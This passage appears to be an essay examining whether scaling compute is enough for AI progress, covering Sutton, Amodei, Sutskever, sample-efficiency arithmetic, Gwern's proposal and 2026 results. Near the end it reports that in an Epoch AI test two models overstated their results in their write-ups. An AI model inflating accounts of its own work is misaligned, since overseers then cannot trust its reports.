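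Other measures give a more even split. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people used language models for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Added compute accounted for about 56% of the time saved as models improved, and everything else, including better algorithms and users' growing skill, accounted for the other 44%.

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained small models using combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of only 3.7. They warn against concluding that work on the models was unimportant, because its main benefit was to stop very large training runs from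 breaking down, which small experiments hardly measure. Small models may also gain more from clean data than large ones.

The clearest evidence against the stronger reading comes from Epoch AI, which observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Its best guess was that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, though it considered anything from twofold to fiftyfold plausible.

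### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify scaling up language models. When Patel raised this in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models clearly use massive computation, but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. The supply of that knowledge runs out once the models have used what is on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede language models, which would make them the next example of methods built on human knowledge being overtaken by methods that rely on computation.

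Sutton also argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He said it has no goal, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and a system can check its knowledge against what happens. Patel answered that predicting the next token is a goal, and that a model in training does adjust when it predicts the token poorly. Sutton did not accept this as a goal, because the predictions don't influence the tokens.

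Patel mainly replied that imitation can be the base for learning from experience. A model that has learned how humans approach problems will get some answers right, which RL can then reward. A system that started from nothing might take a very long time to reach its first success. He pointed out that models trained in this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case because its rules are known, so a system can work out the consequences of a step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

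He conceded that starting from human knowledge never "has to be bad", but said that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. His argument therefore rests on the track record, and later in the interview he described the bitter lesson itself as an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. The latest part of that record favors Patel. He and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to RL, which developers have mostly applied to pretrained language models.

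By 2026 the two positions had moved closer. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". His former student Khurram Javed accepted any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning once people are using it. Javed also had a technical reason for not building on existing models. The algorithms he and Sutton want would learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so a network would have to use them from the start of its training. This is a better argument than the one about researchers' psychology, and an experiment could test it.

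They were less accommodating about synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program. Sutton called it "a big mistake". He argued that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent will always meet things that the simulator's designers left out. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars that had learned largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and correct the simulator. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

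Sutton put the fluent use of language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He offered no way to measure this, so the figure is best read as his impression of how much is missing. In the same answer he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough.

### Oak Lab and the OaK architecture

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to work on what is missing. Sutton had left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton called today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas" (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*).

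Sutton's own proposal is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". His abstract for *The Oak Architecture* describes an RL agent in which every part learns continually. The agent forms its own abstractions in steps. It constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns a behavior that does so (an option), learns to predict the option's results, and plans with those predictions. A household robot might form the feature "the door is open" by itself, rather than getting the idea of a door from a programmer. It could then learn to open doors and plan a trip through the house without considering every movement of its arm.

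The first obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned when it trains on something new. To address this, Sutton would give each parameter its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most parameters hardly change when a new example arrives. The system would also keep adding new units with random parameters, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with.

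Oak Lab's target is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, since storing the parameters alone would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton defends the target with the same trend he used in his 2019 essay. If computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then.

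According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), Sutton said at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that the OaK design is complete in theory but cannot yet be implemented, and that general intelligence may be 5, 10 or even 20 years away.

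## Do Amodei and Sutskever still think that scale is enough?

Unlike Sutton, who judges language models from outside the companies that make them, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever helped to create them. Both co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist for years, then left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company with no products. Amodei still holds the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, which always included factors besides size. Sutskever expects scaling to keep helping but thinks something important is missing.

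### The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis

Amodei called his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It covered more than language models, since researchers were also scaling up RL for games such as Go and Dota, and some treated reasoning as a separate problem. He argued that clever new techniques matter little and that only a few things matter much. In Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview from February 2026, he recalled seven:

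1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and the breadth of what it covers
4. the length of training
5. an objective, the goal that training pursues, that can "scale to the moon"

The sixth and seventh concerned normalization and conditioning, technical measures that keep the calculations stable in a large network.

A company can buy more compute, data and training time, but breadth of data and the choice of objective call for judgment. Amodei's account of the GPT models shows how much they matter. GPT-1 learned from a small body of literary text, much of it fan fiction as he remembers, and getting better at that text did not help much with other kinds. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages linked from Reddit, did generalize. Around that time, Amodei gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, doing a crude form of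 linear regression that nobody had taught it.

The length of the list makes the hypothesis more believable but also harder to test. RL, images and better-filtered text all count as following it. Architecture isn't on the list, although the transformer accounted for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. If the transformer counted as another way of keeping large calculations stable, almost any successful invention could go on the list.

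### Does reinforcement learning scale like pretraining?

Patel reminded Amodei that pretraining had well-known public trends across many orders of magnitude of compute, while RL had no public scaling law. Amodei replied that RL scales the same way. Other companies have published results showing that a model's score on mathematics contests rises log-linearly with training, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. Amodei said Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks.

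Such a curve shows progress only on the tasks a model practices, and it has to flatten as the score nears 100%. Amodei's case therefore depends on transfer from those tasks to others. RL began with narrow tasks such as contest mathematics, then expanded to code, and is now spreading to many others. He expects broad generalization to follow, as it did in pretraining between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Patel asked why, in that case, companies build practice environments to teach models particular programs, such as the messaging tool Slack. Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei said the company wants variety to help models generalize and isn't trying to cover every skill.

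RL also uses compute less efficiently than pretraining, as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains. In pretraining, a model gets a token's worth of information to learn from for every token it produces. In RL on tasks that a machine can check, it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any feedback.

That matters more as RL takes a larger share of total compute. Sutskever believed, based only on what people say on Twitter, that companies already spent more compute on RL than on pretraining. Increasing RL tenfold added only 9% to total compute when RL was 1% of it, but would multiply the total by 5.5 if RL and pretraining had equal shares. Even if the curve kept its shape, following it could therefore require much more compute.

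### Amodei's forecasts

Amodei calls the goal a "country of geniuses in a data center", a large population of AI systems that work at the level of outstanding human experts. When he first saw the scaling trends in 2019, he gave this about a 50% chance. In February 2026 he gave it a 90% chance of happening within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt was about outside events, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. The rest was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

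Patel objected that people get better both at tasks that are easy to check and at tasks that are hard to check, so a forecaster who treats the checkable ones as special must doubt that models generalize as people do. Amodei answered that skills already transfer substantially from checkable tasks to the others, and that the bad outcome would be partial transfer. Much intellectual work is hard to check, so his estimate of general intelligence depends heavily on the amount of transfer, for which he gave no measurement.

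Amodei made a bolder claim in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows, and that another year or two of this would probably bring the country of geniuses. But the published laws predict only loss, and no one could fit a similar curve for general cognitive capability because it has no agreed unit.

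Since then Amodei has spoken more about slowing down. In September he called the "exponential" rate of development a "warning sign", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He described the delay as very substantial in such a close race, which suggests that he expects significant gains from the next pretraining run.

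### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever used to sound closer to Amodei. When Patel first interviewed him, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, one segment was titled "New ideas are overrated". In their second interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, in November 2025, he said that the field had "more companies than ideas". He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said pretraining had been a low-risk investment for companies because a bigger run reliably gave a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and while he thought 100 times more scale would certainly make a difference, he did not believe it would transform everything.

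Sutskever's main reason for doubting that scale is enough was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that is asked to fix a bug, apologizes, and introduces a second one. When told about the second bug, it brings back the first. He also compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student, he said, practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

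Sutskever suspected that companies unintentionally design RL tasks to resemble the tests they want to do well on. That would explain why models score well and still make silly mistakes, but a company could fix the problem by choosing better tasks. His claim of a more fundamental weakness needs separate evidence, for which he relied on the comparison with human learning.

Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever clarified on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) described this as walking back his comments. His post corrected the headlines more than the interview, where he had already said that more scale would help.

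Sutskever has an idea of the missing principle but won't describe it in public. He thinks the $3 billion SSI has raised is enough to test the idea, since the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips each. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. This is a difficulty for SSI, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was far smaller in small experiments than in large ones.

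The two men also have different goals. Sutskever says a human is not an AGI in the usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning. He wants to build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which would know little at first but could learn any job. Efficient learning is therefore part of his goal, whereas Amodei can accept a system that does the work, regardless of how much data it took to train.

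### How much more data do models need than people?

Both men accept that models are less sample-efficient than people, meaning that they learn less from the same amount of data. Patel estimated the gap in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 50,000 times as many tokens at 10 trillion and 500,000 times as many at 100 trillion. Patel estimates that people are anywhere from thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient, depending on the skill.

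He estimates that counting everything a person sees and hears would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and shrink the gap to very roughly a thousandfold. He doubts that this extra input explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of it and are just as intelligent.

Larger models do learn more from each token, so it is natural to ask whether size alone could close the gap. DeepMind's Chinchilla formula gives an answer for models trained in the usual way:

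L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. At the best choice, a small shift either way leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when

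α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is then β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term altogether, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss returned to where it started. The data could therefore shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. If a model needed 50 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would still need about 6 trillion, which is 30,000 times what a person takes in.

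Patel adds that there would still be a limit with different constants. Its size depends heavily on the exponents, though, and would be 1,024 if both were 0.1. The calculation also compares models at equal loss. People acquire their abilities without predicting text as well as a large model, so the formula can't be used to estimate how much data a different kind of learner would need. But it does make it very unlikely that today's training methods would reach human sample efficiency by adding parameters.

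### Does evolution explain the gap?

Amodei calls the gap a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. A language model starts from random numbers, whereas a brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning, with the model using part of those trillions of tokens to acquire what people inherit through evolution. He places learning from the prompt between long-term and short-term human learning, and says that a trained model adapts very well within a context of a million tokens.

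Patel has two replies. First, the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so evolution can't have given us anything like a trained network. It more likely supplied the goals and settings for learning. Second, models remain inefficient learners after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The second reply is stronger, because a small genome could still encode very useful starting assumptions, but evolution can't explain why a model that has already caught up through pretraining needs so much help with the next skill.

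Sutskever accepts evolution as an explanation for sight and movement. He cites Yann LeCun's argument that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, and answers that their vision was good enough long before then, since he could recognize cars at five. But our distant ancestors didn't do mathematics or write code, so if people learn these quickly and reliably, he reasons, they may "just have better machine learning, period."

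This argument rules out an inherited talent specifically for programming, but programmers may still reuse general abilities that evolution shaped for other purposes. Current training would still have to reproduce those abilities. Sutskever also allows that human neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case more compute would be part of the answer.

Some evidence favors Amodei. Gwern lists narrow comparisons in which neural networks seem to learn about as efficiently as people or animals, including translating an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book and matching the vision of chicks raised in virtual reality. Most of the inefficiency may come from training a network from scratch on indiscriminate text. Patel concedes that even very inefficient training can be profitable for common tasks, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions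 of sessions. Inefficiency is an obstacle in jobs full of unfamiliar problems. For those, he says, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

### Gwern's proposal for much larger networks

Gwern proposes his own solution in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he began in 2024 and finished in June 2026. He would train a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words, chosen for variety and stripped of repetition. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, would swing repeatedly between high and low. High rates would push the network out of solutions that rely on memorized facts, and low rates would let it settle into better ones. The run would look like a failure for much of the training, but then many skills should improve at about the same time.

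One pass through the text would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, counting a word as a token, or about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. Gwern expects the main expense to be the trial and error needed to find settings that work. He says that earlier scaling laws don't apply to such a different method, and he is right that the limit of 8.5 comes from models trained in the ordinary way. The limit therefore doesn't rule out his proposal, but that is no reason to think it would succeed, and he calls it "unlikely" himself.

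A disappointing run would prove little, because someone could always say that it had stopped too soon. Gwern therefore suggests a smaller test on the arithmetic problems that are hardest for language models. The new method would pass if accuracy on those problems improved faster than with ordinary training, even if the method did worse on average at first. Success would make size more important than ever, but would also mean that adding ever more data had been a mistake.

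### The critics and the record of 2026

LeCun argued in 2022 that machines must learn how the world works by watching it. Robotics was the obvious test, and the evidence from it still supports him in part. Patel notes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. But Gwern observes that training on robot data has not improved models' other skills, whereas pretraining on language has helped robots a good deal. Sutskever's story of the two bugs supports Gary Marcus's complaint that scaling leaves basic errors in place.

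Work in mathematics counts against the view that these systems can only recombine what they have read. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The question, open for decades, was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator with no such subspace, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

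As with the other recent results in mathematics, the models relied on RL and tools, so it's hard to say how much of the result is due to larger pretraining runs. Amodei can count it as a success for his hypothesis, since RL is on his list. It doesn't answer Sutskever's complaint about how much training a model needs to get such results.

Epoch AI's test of October 2026 bears more directly on the plan to automate AI research. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. A program can measure how well a training method works, so this isn't one of the hard-to-check tasks that Amodei still had doubts about. But each measurement requires an expensive experiment,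 so models get far fewer chances to learn from mistakes than they do when their proofs are checked. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.
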